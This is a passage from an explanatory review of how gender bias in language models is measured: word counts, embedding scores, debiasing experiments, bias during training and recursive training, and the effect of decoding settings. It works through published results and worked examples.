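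### What newer debiasing studies score

Recent studies often use tests that fall between a count and an embedding measure. *RobustDebias* (2026) reports the sentence version of WEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The last two are sets of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and a model without bias on them would prefer the stereotyped sentence half the time. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) tests a new form of gender swapping on StereoSet and downstream measures, and examines how next-word probabilities shift.

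*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) includes a small check of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, using a sentence about a nurse or doctor who works in a famous hospital, with the pronoun left blank. The original model strongly preferred "she" for the nurse and "he" for the doctor, and debiasing narrowed the gap between the pronouns in both cases.

Tests like these are closer to a model's behaviour than angles between vectors are, but they use fixed sentences. Qian and colleagues' results show why it is still useful to count words in freely generated text. At λ = 0.01, the gap between male and female words after occupation prompts fell by 92 percent, while the raw count in the generated documents fell by 7 percent.

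*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) calls the evidence mixed on whether debiased representations lead to fairer behaviour. It adds that the early negative results came mainly from static word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector, so they may not apply to newer models.

### Bias that remains without a gender direction

Static vectors allow an unusually clean test of what a low embedding score means, because researchers can set the score to exactly zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this by removing the part of each neutral word's vector that lay along the gender direction. They also placed each neutral word equally far from both words in pairs such as "he" and "she". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined these vectors and a second set. The second set came from a version of GloVe trained to confine gender to a single coordinate, which users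 could then drop.

They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original vectors, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. An algorithm then sorted the 1,000 debiased vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. In another test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and had it predict the original gender lean of 4,000 others:

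| Vectors | Clusters match gender, before | After | Classifier accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Gender-neutral GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Across the list of professions, the correlation between a profession's original bias and the number of male-leaning words among its neighbours fell from 0.747 to 0.606 with Bolukbasi and colleagues' method. With gender-neutral GloVe it barely changed, from 0.820 to 0.792.

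So much remained because removing the gender direction leaves the neighbourhoods of occupation words almost unchanged. The average absolute cosine between an occupation and the gender direction was only 0.08 in Bolukbasi and colleagues' vectors. If two occupations have a cosine of 0.5 with each other and each has a cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction, removing that direction lowers the cosine between them from 0.500 to 0.497. Even if each has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction, the cosine between them falls only to 0.45.

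WEAT also found bias in these debiased vectors. Gonen and Goldberg used first names in place of words such as "girl" and "brother", which the debiasing methods had already handled. Female and male names still differed significantly in their associations with family versus career, the arts versus mathematics, and the arts versus science.

Schröder and colleagues object that the clusters may not represent gender at all, because different kinds of occupation could form separate groups for other reasons and happen to line up with stereotypes. The objection has some force, since the most biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other, which an algorithm could separate by topic. In the planted-bias follow-up, a test based on neighbours had a correlation of 0.59 with the planted gender bias, but clustering and classification tests reached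 only 0.16 and 0.18. High accuracy in separating two groups of words is therefore weak evidence of how much bias a model has.

But the objection doesn't make a low projection score more reassuring, because a system that uses the vectors can exploit those groups whatever produced them. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a résumé-screening program that learns from past decisions to favour men. It could do this through words common on men's résumés, without seeing an applicant's gender or using the gender direction. For this reason, later methods such as null-space projection remove many directions, one after another.

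## How the measures move while a model is being trained

The planted-bias experiments scored models after training had finished. Researchers can also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and score each one. If the training text stays the same, a lexical count of that text is fixed, and only the model's scores can change. If developers retrain a model on its own output, the text changes too.

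### Three phases in a small model

In *The Birth of Bias*, Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained three copies of an LSTM on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. Each copy started from different random values and trained for 40 epochs (full passes through the text). They saved checkpoints most often in the first epoch, when the model changed fastest. In the doctoral dissertation *Taking a Step Back*, Van der Wal (2026) revised some of the figures and repeated parts of the analysis on newer models.

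They first looked for where the model stores gender. At each checkpoint, they trained a linear classifier to tell male from female words by their vectors, using 82 pairs such as "son" and "daughter". Its accuracy on words held back for testing was about 85 percent by the end of the first epoch and 93 percent after three. Most of the gender information ended up in one of the 650 numbers in each vector, which they call the gender unit. A classifier using only this number started at chance and reached about 90 percent accuracy after four epochs.

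They divide training into three phases:

- **Formation** lasts for roughly the first 30 percent of the first epoch. The number that best separates male from female words keeps changing, and none of the early candidates becomes the final gender unit.
- **Consolidation** follows once the gender unit is fixed. Training gradually rearranges the other vectors around it.
- **Specialisation** starts after about three epochs. The gender signal grows stronger and more concentrated.

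The gender unit mainly separates female words from all others, while information about male words is spread across the rest of the vector. Van der Wal and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that language models predict masculine words by default and feminine words only after an explicit cue.

### What predicts an occupation's score

For 54 occupations, van der Wal and colleagues then calculated an embedding score:

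score(w) = g · w

Here w is the occupation's vector and g is the direction that best separates nine male words from nine female ones. At each checkpoint, the researchers correlated the occupations' scores with their frequency in the training text, their PMI with the gendered words (within 35 words), and the share of women in each job in the United States.

During formation, only frequency predicted the scores to any extent. It lost its predictive power during consolidation, when the difference between male and female PMI became a better predictor than either PMI value alone. The scores' correlation with labour statistics rose to about 0.4 by the end of consolidation and stayed there. The correlation is about 0.5 in the dissertation, which uses rank correlations.

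Frequency also distorts static word embeddings, but here part of its effect is probably that rarer words take longer to acquire a gender score, because a vector can't hold much information about gender until training has adjusted it enough. "Nurse" appears 783 times in the training text and "receptionist" 66 times. Both ended up with a strong female score, but "nurse" acquired it earlier.

The PMI difference correlated with the labour statistics at only 0.33, lower than the correlation for the vectors trained on the same text and far lower than the 0.69 that Valentini and colleagues found for PMI on all of Wikipedia. Small counts are one likely reason. PMI is unreliable for words as rare as "receptionist", whereas the LSTM, like skip-gram, can draw on similar words.

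The labour figures also introduce errors. They list pathologists as 97.5 percent women, which is probably the figure for speech-language pathologists, and painters as 5.7 percent women, which is probably the figure for house painters. In Wikipedia, "pathologist" and "painter" are more likely to refer to doctors and artists.

### Agreement over time and agreement across words

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the embedding score with a second score based on whole sentences. They used 276 templates, such as "A janitor is playing the guitar", and replaced the occupation with "man" and then with "woman":

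score(o) = average of [ cos(occupation sentence, "man" sentence) − cos(occupation sentence, "woman" sentence) ]

They call this downstream bias, but the score is based on cosines between the LSTM's internal vectors. It is therefore a second embedding measure rather than a test of what the model writes or decides.

The average size of the word score grew fastest in the first half of the first epoch, kept rising, and levelled off only in the last 20 epochs. The average size of the sentence score rose sharply within the first few batches of text, settled during the first epoch and then barely changed. The 2022 paper gives its final level as about 0.3, while the dissertation gives about 0.01. If the dissertation's charts are correct, the lower figure must be right, because all the occupations plotted there lie between −0.04 and 0.04.

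Across occupations, however, the scores agreed fairly well by the end of training. The 2022 paper reports a correlation of about 0.6 at epoch 40, and the dissertation reports a rank correlation of 0.48. With 54 occupations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.48 figure is roughly 0.24 to 0.66.

Two measures can agree about which occupations are biased without agreeing about how bias changes during training. Suppose "nurse", "clerk" and "engineer" have word scores of −1, 0 and 1 and sentence scores of −0.02, 0 and 0.02. If further training doubles the word scores but leaves the sentence scores unchanged, average bias doubles on one measure and stays the same on the other, while the correlation across the three occupations is still 1. The measures can also agree about the change over time but not about which occupations are biased, for example if both averages rise, one because of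 "nurse" and the other because of "engineer".

During the LSTM's formation phase, the averages of the two measures rose together, but the rank correlation across occupations was only 0.09 at the end of that phase. By the end of the first epoch, the correlation had reached 0.53, but the averages no longer moved together. A high correlation across occupations in a finished model is therefore weak evidence that two measures will both register a change during training or after debiasing.

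The averages may split partly because the scores use different formulas. The word score is a projection, which equals the length of the word's vector times the cosine of its angle with g (if g has length 1). If training lengthens the vectors without changing their direction, the word score rises, while a score made of cosines stays the same. The levelling off after epoch 20 coincides with a planned cut in the learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the model smaller, so it may have more to do with the training schedule than with gender.

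### Removing gender directions one at a time

To find out whether the word vectors influence the sentence score, van der Wal and colleagues used iterative null-space projection. This method trains a classifier to separate male from female words, takes the direction g that it relies on, and removes that direction from every vector:

new w = w − (w · g) g

Here g has length 1. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the first axis represents gender, "nurse" changes from (0.28, 0.96) to (0, 0.96). The method then trains a new classifier to find any remaining direction that separates the genders, and repeats the process.

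Ten rounds of the method on each model lowered the sentence score at both epoch 1 and epoch 40. Perplexity hardly changed for the first three rounds and got worse from the fourth. The method worked much better at epoch 40, where the average sentence score started higher and ended lower than at epoch 1, presumably because gender was by then concentrated in fewer directions.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the word vectors directly and the sentence score changed with them. Bordia and Bowman's penalty on input embeddings had a weaker and less regular effect, but they applied it during training and counted words in generated text instead of comparing vectors. In the projection experiment, the model could not relearn what the projection removed.

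The first round affected the two scores differently. In the word vectors, it sharply reduced the female bias of "receptionist", "nurse", "librarian" and "therapist", but the average male bias of "mechanic", "engineer", "scientist" and "architect" increased. In the sentence score, male bias fell more than female bias. Both kinds of bias fell clearly on both measures only after several rounds.

The rise in male bias in the word vectors fits the way the model stores gender. The first round mostly removes the gender unit, which marks female words. Projecting on the old direction then gives exactly zero, so the next score has to use a newly fitted direction. This new direction relies on the rest of the vector, which holds most of the information about male words, and occupations such as "engineer" can score higher on it than before. Van der Wal and colleagues have no satisfying explanation for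 the opposite pattern in the sentence score.

### BERT, Pythia and OLMo

Van der Wal repeated the comparison on BERT and on the smallest version of Pythia, a family of models released for research on training. The table gives the rank correlation between the word and sentence scores at three checkpoints:

| Model | Early | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (30% of epoch 1, epoch 1, epoch 40) | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
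| BERT (1%, 10%, 100% of training) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Pythia (0.7%, 9.8%, 100% of training) | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Pythia developed much as the LSTM did, but in BERT the agreement weakened over training. Van der Wal suggests this may be because BERT is trained to predict hidden words and reads text in both directions. The early checkpoints are hard to compare because after 1 percent of its training, BERT had already trained on about 2.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), as many as the LSTM did in 29 epochs. Any formation phase in BERT could have ended well before the first checkpoint in the table. Neither transformer had a single dominant gender unit, and a classifier needed up to a tenth of the numbers in each vector to identify gender reliably.

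A lexical count of the training text is harder to obtain for models of this size, but open models make it possible. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, sampled the training text of OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. Their test sentences come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. One pair states that Italy is full of "lazy" people or of "diligent" people, and the count for it is:

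PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

where words count as occurring together if they are within 40 words of each other. At each checkpoint, they correlated this difference with the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. There was no positive correlation before training. From step 2,000 onward, the correlation was significant for both models on both sets of sentences. In OLMo 2 it rose sharply at first and then stayed fairly stable, including through the later stages that turn a base model into a chat assistant.

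This agreement is measured across test items that cover several kinds of bias, including gender. It relates a count to the model's preferences between sentences, which is closer to behaviour than comparing two sets of vectors. The average preference for stereotypes followed a similar course. In OLMo 2 1B, most of the rise came in the first 7 percent of pretraining, the first stage of training on general text.

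Yahia and colleagues' results also show that 50 percent is a poor baseline for CrowS-Pairs. Before any training, OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence in 56.87 percent of the 320 gender pairs and in only 20.72 percent of the religion pairs. An untrained model gives every token nearly the same probability. Yahia and colleagues divide each sentence's log-probability by its length in bytes, so such a model should favour whichever sentence has fewer tokens per byte, which makes the starting score depend on how the test sentences are worded. After 20,000 training steps, the gender score was 63.44 percent, about 13 points above 50 percent but less than 7 points above the untrained model's score.

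*How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the genders associated with occupations in OLMo 7B's training text with those in the model's answers to prompts. The associations were stronger in the answers than in the text. Versions tuned to follow instructions showed somewhat less bias but kept the stereotyped pattern overall. A count of the training text can therefore predict which occupations the model associates with women without predicting how strongly it does so.

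Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked models to write about invented people whose gender the prompt did not specify. Training after the base model stage made the models choose women more often across occupations, but the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted.

Suppose a base model writes 90 percent of nurses and 10 percent of engineers as women, and the tuned model writes 95 percent and 20 percent as women. The odds that a nurse is a woman fall from 81 times the odds for an engineer to 76 times. With equal numbers of nurses and engineers, the share of stereotyped pairs falls from 0.90 to 0.875. Both measures of stereotyping barely change, even though the share of engineers who are women has doubled.

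### A model retrained on its own biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin studied recursive training using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labelled by gender and profession. In round 0, they trained the model on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers for each of 28 professions. In each of five further rounds, the model wrote a new set of biographies and they trained on those.

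They generated the text either by having the model continue the first 30 tokens of a human biography (seeded generation) or by showing it three human biographies from a profession and asking for a new one (few-shot generation). They also compared starting each round of training from the previous round's model, which makes the training fully recursive, with starting every round from the same fixed checkpoint, so that only the text carries over.

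The experiment included no pronoun counts for the generated text and no embedding bias score, so it can't show whether a lexical count and an embedding measure agree. It used embeddings only to check how closely the generated text resembled human text. It does show how other bias scores change during recursive training, and how much those changes depend on how the text was generated.

The main score is a downstream measure called the equal-opportunity gap. The model reads a human-written biography and chooses between the right profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession,

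gap = % of men's biographies classified correctly − % of women's

and the overall gap is the square root of the average squared gap. The model also took CrowS-Pairs (the gender pairs only) and SoFA, which measures how much the probability of a stereotyped statement varies with the gender term in it. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, tracked general ability. These are the results under recursive training:

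| Round | Seeded: gap | SoFA | CrowS-Pairs, % | MMLU, % | Few-shot: gap | SoFA | CrowS-Pairs, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 0.509 | 57.81 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 0.509 | 57.81 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 0.649 | 61.25 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 0.510 | 59.69 | 40.55 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 0.758 | 56.87 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 0.783 | 58.44 | 38.80 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 0.829 | 57.19 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 0.791 | 58.75 | 29.23 |
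| 4 | 20.37 | 0.895 | 59.06 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 0.742 | 56.56 | 26.85 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 1.020 | 55.63 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 0.714 | 58.75 | 24.63 |

With seeded generation, the gap grew by almost half and the SoFA score doubled, while the CrowS-Pairs share rose, fell and ended slightly below its starting point. With few-shot generation, the gap rose for two rounds and then fell almost to where it started. Over the six rounds, the gap and the SoFA score correlate at 0.87 with seeded generation and only 0.31 with few-shot generation. Both runs started from the same model, and the two measures clearly tracked each other better in the seeded run, although the correlations are rough because each run has only six points.

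### Larger differences without more stereotyping

The movement in the CrowS-Pairs share is too small to interpret. The scores of 57.81, 61.25 and 55.63 percent correspond to 185, 196 and 178 of 320 pairs, and a share based on that many pairs has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The share also varies by chance between training runs. Yahia and colleagues scored ten versions of a Pythia model that differed only in random seed, and the highest and lowest shares for the full set of 1,677 pairs were 3.94 points apart.

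A second CrowS-Pairs score, the average likelihood gap between the two sentences of a pair, did increase with seeded generation, from 2.93 to 4.05. However, the model didn't give the stereotyped sentence the higher likelihood more often. SoFA also measures the size of differences in likelihood, so its increase may partly reflect the same change. A model that has drifted away from ordinary text could give more extreme probabilities to sentences whether or not they involve a stereotype.

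The equal-opportunity gap is better evidence of stereotyping, because the results for each profession show which gender the model favours. By round 5 of seeded training, when the choice was between "attorney" and "paralegal", the model recognised male attorneys 49 percentage points more often than female attorneys, up from 20.5 points in round 0. When the choice was between "nurse" and "physician", it recognised female nurses 43 points more often than male nurses, up from 9.

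These two professions account for about two thirds of the increase in the squared gaps. Without them, the overall gap would have risen from 13.0 to 15.6 instead of from 13.2 to 19.4. Even so, the gap grew in 20 of the 28 professions. In some professions it moved erratically. For the profession of model, it went from 7 points in favour of men to 21 in favour of women, then to 24 in favour of men. For interior designers, it widened from 30 points in favour of women at the start to 49 in round 4, then fell to 21 in round 5.

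The recovery with few-shot generation is less encouraging than it looks. By round 5, the model scored 24.63 percent on MMLU, about what guessing among four answers would give, and its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80 to 72 percent. An inaccurate classifier can still have a small gap. One that answers "attorney" for every attorney and every paralegal has a gap of zero for both professions, because within each profession it is equally accurate for men and women. The attorney gap fell from 44 points in round 2 to 0.2 in round 5, but the nurse gap grew from 9 to 29 points and the teacher gap from 1 to 25, both in favour of women. The overall gap was almost the same in rounds 0 and 5, but different professions accounted for it.

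### Continuing, restarting and training on human text

Proskurina and colleagues also ran a control in which the model kept training on the human-written biographies. The averages below cover every round after round 0:

| Training | Average gap | Final gap | Final SoFA | Final CrowS-Pairs, % | Final MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 12.2 | 12.57 | – | – | 34.57 |
| Seeded, continuing | 17.4 | 19.38 | 1.020 | 55.63 | 32.08 |
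| Seeded, restarting | 17.1 | 17.92 | 0.656 | 56.25 | 39.14 |
| Few-shot, continuing | 15.6 | 13.45 | 0.714 | 58.75 | 24.63 |
| Few-shot, restarting | 17.9 | 18.90 | 0.726 | 61.56 | 37.31 |

The control is the best evidence that generated text widened the gap. With more training on human biographies, the gap stayed between 11 and 13 points, even though MMLU fell nearly as much as with seeded recursive training. The control has no SoFA or CrowS-Pairs results, so it can't show whether the rise in SoFA also required generated text.

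Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting from a fixed checkpoint partly reduces the damage. With seeded generation, the reduction was clear on SoFA, but the average gap was almost the same as with continued training. With few-shot generation, restarting led to a larger final gap, probably because the model stayed capable enough to treat men and women differently.

They also argue that bias grows before the usual signs of decline appear. The first round supports this, since the gap rose by about 3 points in both recursive runs while MMLU fell by less than 2. They also cite a fall in perplexity from 16.07 to 10.55 as evidence that the model had not yet declined, but this evidence is much weaker. They measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so the drop may mean only that the generated biographies were becoming easier to predict.

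### Amplification compared with an equilibrium

Kattamuri and colleagues proposed that recursive generation settles at an equilibrium level of bias. With seeded recursive training, the SoFA score showed no sign of settling, increasing by 0.140, 0.109, 0.071, 0.066 and 0.125 in successive rounds. The seeded runs that restarted look more like an equilibrium. The gap rose to 17.51 in the first round and was 17.92 in the fifth, although it dipped to 14.15 in between.

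The difference could come from what carries over between rounds. Gemma's parameters never changed, and restarting Qwen from a fixed checkpoint is similar because each round begins with the same parameters. With continued training, changes to the parameters also carry over, and small changes can build up. But every run of the biography experiment started from the same gap of 13.18, so these runs can't show that the gap settles at one level. Showing that would require runs that start well above and well below that level.

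The two experiments also differ in how much human text they kept using. Gemma worked from its own output after the first round, while Qwen received fresh human text every round. With 30-token seeds, only about half of each generated biography was the model's own writing. The opening of a biography often contains "he" or "she" (one seed begins "She received her BS degree in Nutrition"), so human writers had already determined the gender of many of the people described.

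A count of pronouns by profession in the seeded biographies would probably have changed little from round to round, even as the model trained on them became much worse at recognising male nurses and female attorneys. Few-shot generation left each person's gender to the model, so the same count would show whether it wrote about more female nurses and male surgeons as training went on.

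## Generated text scored by word lists, word vectors and human readers

Counting the women and men in generated biographies requires a rule for deciding whether each text is about a woman or a man. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) applied three such rules to the same texts, one using a word list and two using word vectors, and compared the results with human readers' judgements.

BOLD is a collection of 23,679 sentence openings from English Wikipedia, of which 10,195 mention a profession, as in "A flight nurse is a registered". GPT-2, BERT and CTRL completed the openings. CTRL takes a code that sets the style of its text, and the researchers ran it with one code for Wikipedia and two for Reddit forums. The original Wikipedia sentences served as a sixth source of text. Since the profession openings name the profession, a scoring rule only has to identify the gender.

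### Three rules for labelling a text

The counting rule uses nine male words (he, him, his, himself, man, men, he's, boy and boys) and their nine female equivalents. A text counts as male if it contains more male words than female ones, female if it contains more female words, and neutral if it contains no words from either list.

The vector rules first score each word by its cosine with the she-minus-he direction:

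b = cos(w, she − he)

The score is positive for female words and negative for male ones. The obvious next step would be to average b over the text. Dhamala and colleagues rejected this because neutral words outnumber gendered ones in almost any text and pull the average towards zero. They gave the gendered words more influence in two ways:

weighted average = Σ b|b| / Σ |b|

strongest word = the b furthest from zero

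Under either rule, a text counts as female if it scores 0.25 or above and male if it scores −0.25 or below. The researchers chose these thresholds by scoring a few texts whose gender they knew.

Suppose a ten-word text contains "she", with a score of 0.6, "king", with a score of −0.4, and eight words that score zero. The weighted average is (0.36 − 0.16) / (0.6 + 0.4), or 0.2, so the text counts as neutral. The rule that uses only the strongest word labels the text female because that word is "she". The counting rule also labels it female, because its list includes "she" but not "king". If a word that scores zero replaced "king", both vector rules would give 0.6, but the plain average would be only 0.06, too low to label the text female.

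The vectors came from Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiased set, in which "nurse" and "engineer" should score zero for gender. Most of the score therefore comes from gendered words like "king" and "actress". This makes the vector rules work much like a longer, weighted word list, which is one reason to expect them to agree with the word count.

### The same order of professions, but not of models

The table shows how many male texts each rule found for every female one:

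| Professions | GPT-2, count | GPT-2, weighted average | GPT-2, strongest word | BERT, count | BERT, weighted average | BERT, strongest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 7.47 | 7.00 | 7.68 | 6.88 | 3.80 | 2.90 |
| Industry and manufacturing | 2.76 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Arts and entertainment | 2.21 | 2.08 | 2.17 | 1.53 | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| Healthcare and medicine | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

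Within each of the six sources, all three rules rank the four groups in the same order. Science and technology always has the highest ratio of male to female texts, and healthcare always has the lowest.

The rules agree less well on which gender is in the majority. In BERT's texts about the arts, the count labels 104 texts male and 68 female, while the strongest-word rule labels 133 male and 153 female. The texts added by the second rule are mostly female, probably because the counting list lacks words such as "actress". The majority also changes for industrial jobs in two other sources, but the numbers there are small enough that chance could explain it. For example, the count labels 23 of Wikipedia's industrial sentences male and 17 female. Only 6.57 percent of all the profession texts received a gender label.

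Dhamala and colleagues also average the four ratios to compare the sources. By the strongest-word rule, GPT-2 leans most towards men, with an average ratio of 3.2. The same calculation on their other figures puts Wikipedia first by the weighted-average rule (3.8) and CTRL in its Wikipedia style first by the count (3.6). These averages depend heavily on science and technology, where the weighted-average rule classified 64 Wikipedia sentences as male and only five as female. Two more female sentences would have lowered Wikipedia's average ratio from 3.8 to 2.9.

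### What the readers judged

For the validation, at least three crowd workers labelled each of 1,020 profession texts as male, female or neutral, and the researchers kept the majority label. They replaced profession names with "XYZ" so that workers would not guess the gender from the job.

| Rule | Rank correlation with readers | Accuracy | Neutral labels that readers shared | Readers' neutral texts that the rule labelled neutral |
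|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.8785 | 84.7% | 60.0% | 92.5% |
| Weighted average | 0.9186 | 89.0% | 72.9% | 78.0% |
| Strongest word | 0.9126 | 91.3% | 87.7% | 76.6% |

The count typically errs by scoring a text as neutral when people read it as male, as with a sentence about a businessman or a king that contains no pronoun. Readers saw a gender in 40 percent of the texts that the count labelled neutral. When the count did assign a gender, it was right at least 96 percent of the time. The vector rules tend to make the opposite error, labelling a text male when readers find it neutral.

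The error rates apply only to this sample, which the researchers drew from the whole range of scores. The published accuracy figures imply that readers rated only about a fifth to a quarter of the sample as neutral, whereas the automatic rules assigned no gender to more than 93 percent of the full set. If the strongest-word rule had mislabelled 23 percent of all neutral texts, as it did in the sample, it would have assigned a gender to far more texts than it did.

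Agreement is high here because the readers and the rules both labeled texts by the gender they mention. Workers were instructed to choose the main gender expressed and not to treat professions such as nurse or programmer as gendered. One example for "male" describes a nurse and then uses "he". Nobody judged whether an association was stereotyped, so a text about a female nurse and one about a female welder should get the same label.

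The correlations of about 0.9 are therefore good evidence that the rules can detect gender. Measuring bias also requires comparing the numbers of texts labeled male and female across professions. The correlations provide no evidence for embedding measures based on occupation prototypes, such as the one used by Kattamuri and colleagues.

### Balanced text without fairer embeddings

Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, used the strongest-word rule to test whether they could balance a model's output. They distilled a 12-layer GPT-2 "teacher" into a six-layer "student" by training the student on the teacher's next-word probabilities as well as on ordinary text.

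They changed the training by using gender swapping and by altering the teacher's probabilities, based on a comparison of its predictions after a phrase such as "She works as a" with those after "He works as a". The most effective version took the higher of the two probabilities for each word and rescaled the results to add up to 1. If the teacher gave "nurse" a probability of 0.10 after "she" and 0.02 after "he", the student would learn a value near 0.10 for both.

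The output's score is calculated by dividing the smaller of the numbers of male and female texts by the larger in each of BOLD's 18 profession groups, then averaging the results. A score of 1 means every group has as many male texts as female ones, although the sculptors in a balanced group could still be mostly female and the painters mostly male.

They also tested the embeddings with a version of the Word Embedding Association Test that samples each word's vector in many contexts. Finally, they trained a classifier on top of each model to identify professions from biographies, and measured the average difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies:

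| Student model | Balance of output | Career/family effect | Maths/arts effect | Science/arts effect | Gap in biography accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.492 | 0.314 | 0.311 | −0.065 | 0.100 |
| Altered teacher only | 0.565 | 0.245 | 0.223 | −0.113 | 0.098 |
| Swapped text only | 0.748 | 0.366 | 0.274 | 0.016 | 0.104 |
| Both changes | 0.901 | 0.532 | 0.352 | 0.260 | 0.102 |

With both changes, the output was close to balanced, and perplexity rose only from 40.88 to 41.73. But the embedding effects were further from zero on all three tests, and the accuracy gap stayed at about 10 percentage points. A simpler remedy, deleting gendered words from the biographies, cut that gap to 6.6 points without lowering accuracy.

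The two measures disagreed even more for the full-size GPT-2. Further training with swapped text raised its balance score from 0.561 to 0.821, while its science/arts effect went from −0.040 to 0.752. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the embedding test did not correlate with fairness in generated text.

The mismatch has several possible causes. None of the three embedding tests concerns professions. The career/family test uses first names, which the swapping dictionary did not cover. In a manual check of 500 swapped texts, 22 were wrong, mostly because a man's name was now paired with "she". The student models also started from GPT-2's weights and trained on only a tenth of the available text, so older associations could have survived, as they seem to have done in Qian and colleagues' vectors.

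Gupta and colleagues kept each language model fixed and trained only a small biography classifier on top of it, using biographies written by people. The classifier could learn gender differences from those biographies, a source of bias independent of what the language model tended to write.

These results are a strong reason not to treat balanced output as proof that a model is fair elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about whether a word count and an embedding measure would disagree on the same association. The embedding and biography results also lack margins of error.

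### How temperature changes a count

The balance of generated text also depends on the decoding settings, which control how the program picks words from the model's probabilities. One common setting is the temperature T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that, after a sentence about a nurse, a model gives "she" a probability of 0.7 and "he" 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "she" becomes

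0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.84

Other settings give different shares from the same model:

| Setting | "She" after the nurse sentence |
|---|---|
| Greedy (always the likeliest word) | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 77% |
| Temperature 1 | 70% |
| Temperature 2 | 60% |

Pronoun counts in the output would change with each setting, although the model's parameters and embeddings stay the same. An embedding measure that uses those internal vectors would therefore give all five rows the same score, while one that encodes the generated text could give them different scores.

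Two other settings limit the choice of words. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely words, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the nurse example, a top-p value of 0.7 or lower would remove "he". BOLD's BERT texts were generated with a temperature of 0.7, and its GPT-2 texts with a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.95, so some of the difference between the two models may come from the settings.

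The total number of women in a text can hide the effect of temperature. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.7 after a sentence about a nurse, and "he" a probability of 0.7 after a sentence about an engineer. With equal numbers of nurses and engineers, switching from sampling at temperature 1 to greedy decoding raises the expected share of pronouns that match the stereotype from 0.7 to 1, but the expected share of women stays at half.

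This may partly explain a small difference in *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026), in which Qwen2.5-7B wrote stories about people in 60 occupations. Women were the main characters in 78.6 percent of the stories at a temperature of 1 and 81.7 percent with greedy decoding. These overall shares do not show how much the share of women changed within each occupation.

### Swings in regard, sentiment and toxicity

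Two studies from 2022 tested decoding settings more widely, but they mainly measured sentiment, toxicity or regard (a classifier's estimate of how favourably a text portrays a group of people) rather than pronoun counts. Their results show how much settings can affect a bias score in general, but not how much they affect associations between gender and jobs.

Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, used GPT-2 and GPT-Neo to generate 100 texts per prompt at each decoding setting, with prompts such as "The man worked as" and gendered openings from BOLD. Changing only top-k moved the share of GPT-2's texts with negative regard from 17.4 to 36.3 percent for Christians and from 16.5 to 36.8 percent for Asian people.

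Gaps between groups narrowed as sampling became looser, even though no group did better. As the temperature rose, the share of GPT-2's texts with negative regard increased from 15.6 to 28.1 percent for women and from 26.6 to 32.9 percent for men. The gap fell from 11 points to about 5 because the share for women rose faster, so reporting only the gap would make this look like an improvement. Some settings also reversed which of two groups received more negative text.

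Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, found that several other experimental choices led to contradictory results. They divided the average toxicity of GPT-2's texts about women by the average for men. With BOLD's prompts, the ratio rose from 1.07 to 1.43 when they lengthened the texts from 10 to 50 tokens. With simple templates, such as "The woman is the most", the same change lowered the ratio from 1.27 to 1.23. Among ten-token texts, those about men were more toxic at a temperature of 0.6, while those about women were more toxic at a temperature of 1.

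The scoring tool could also change the conclusion. Two sentiment analysers gave ratios of 1.03 and 0.94 for GPT-2's texts, a small difference but on opposite sides of 1. The gap was much larger for GPT-3 under one combination of settings, where the toxicity ratio between two groups was 1.83 with the Detoxify classifier and 0.85 with Perspective API.

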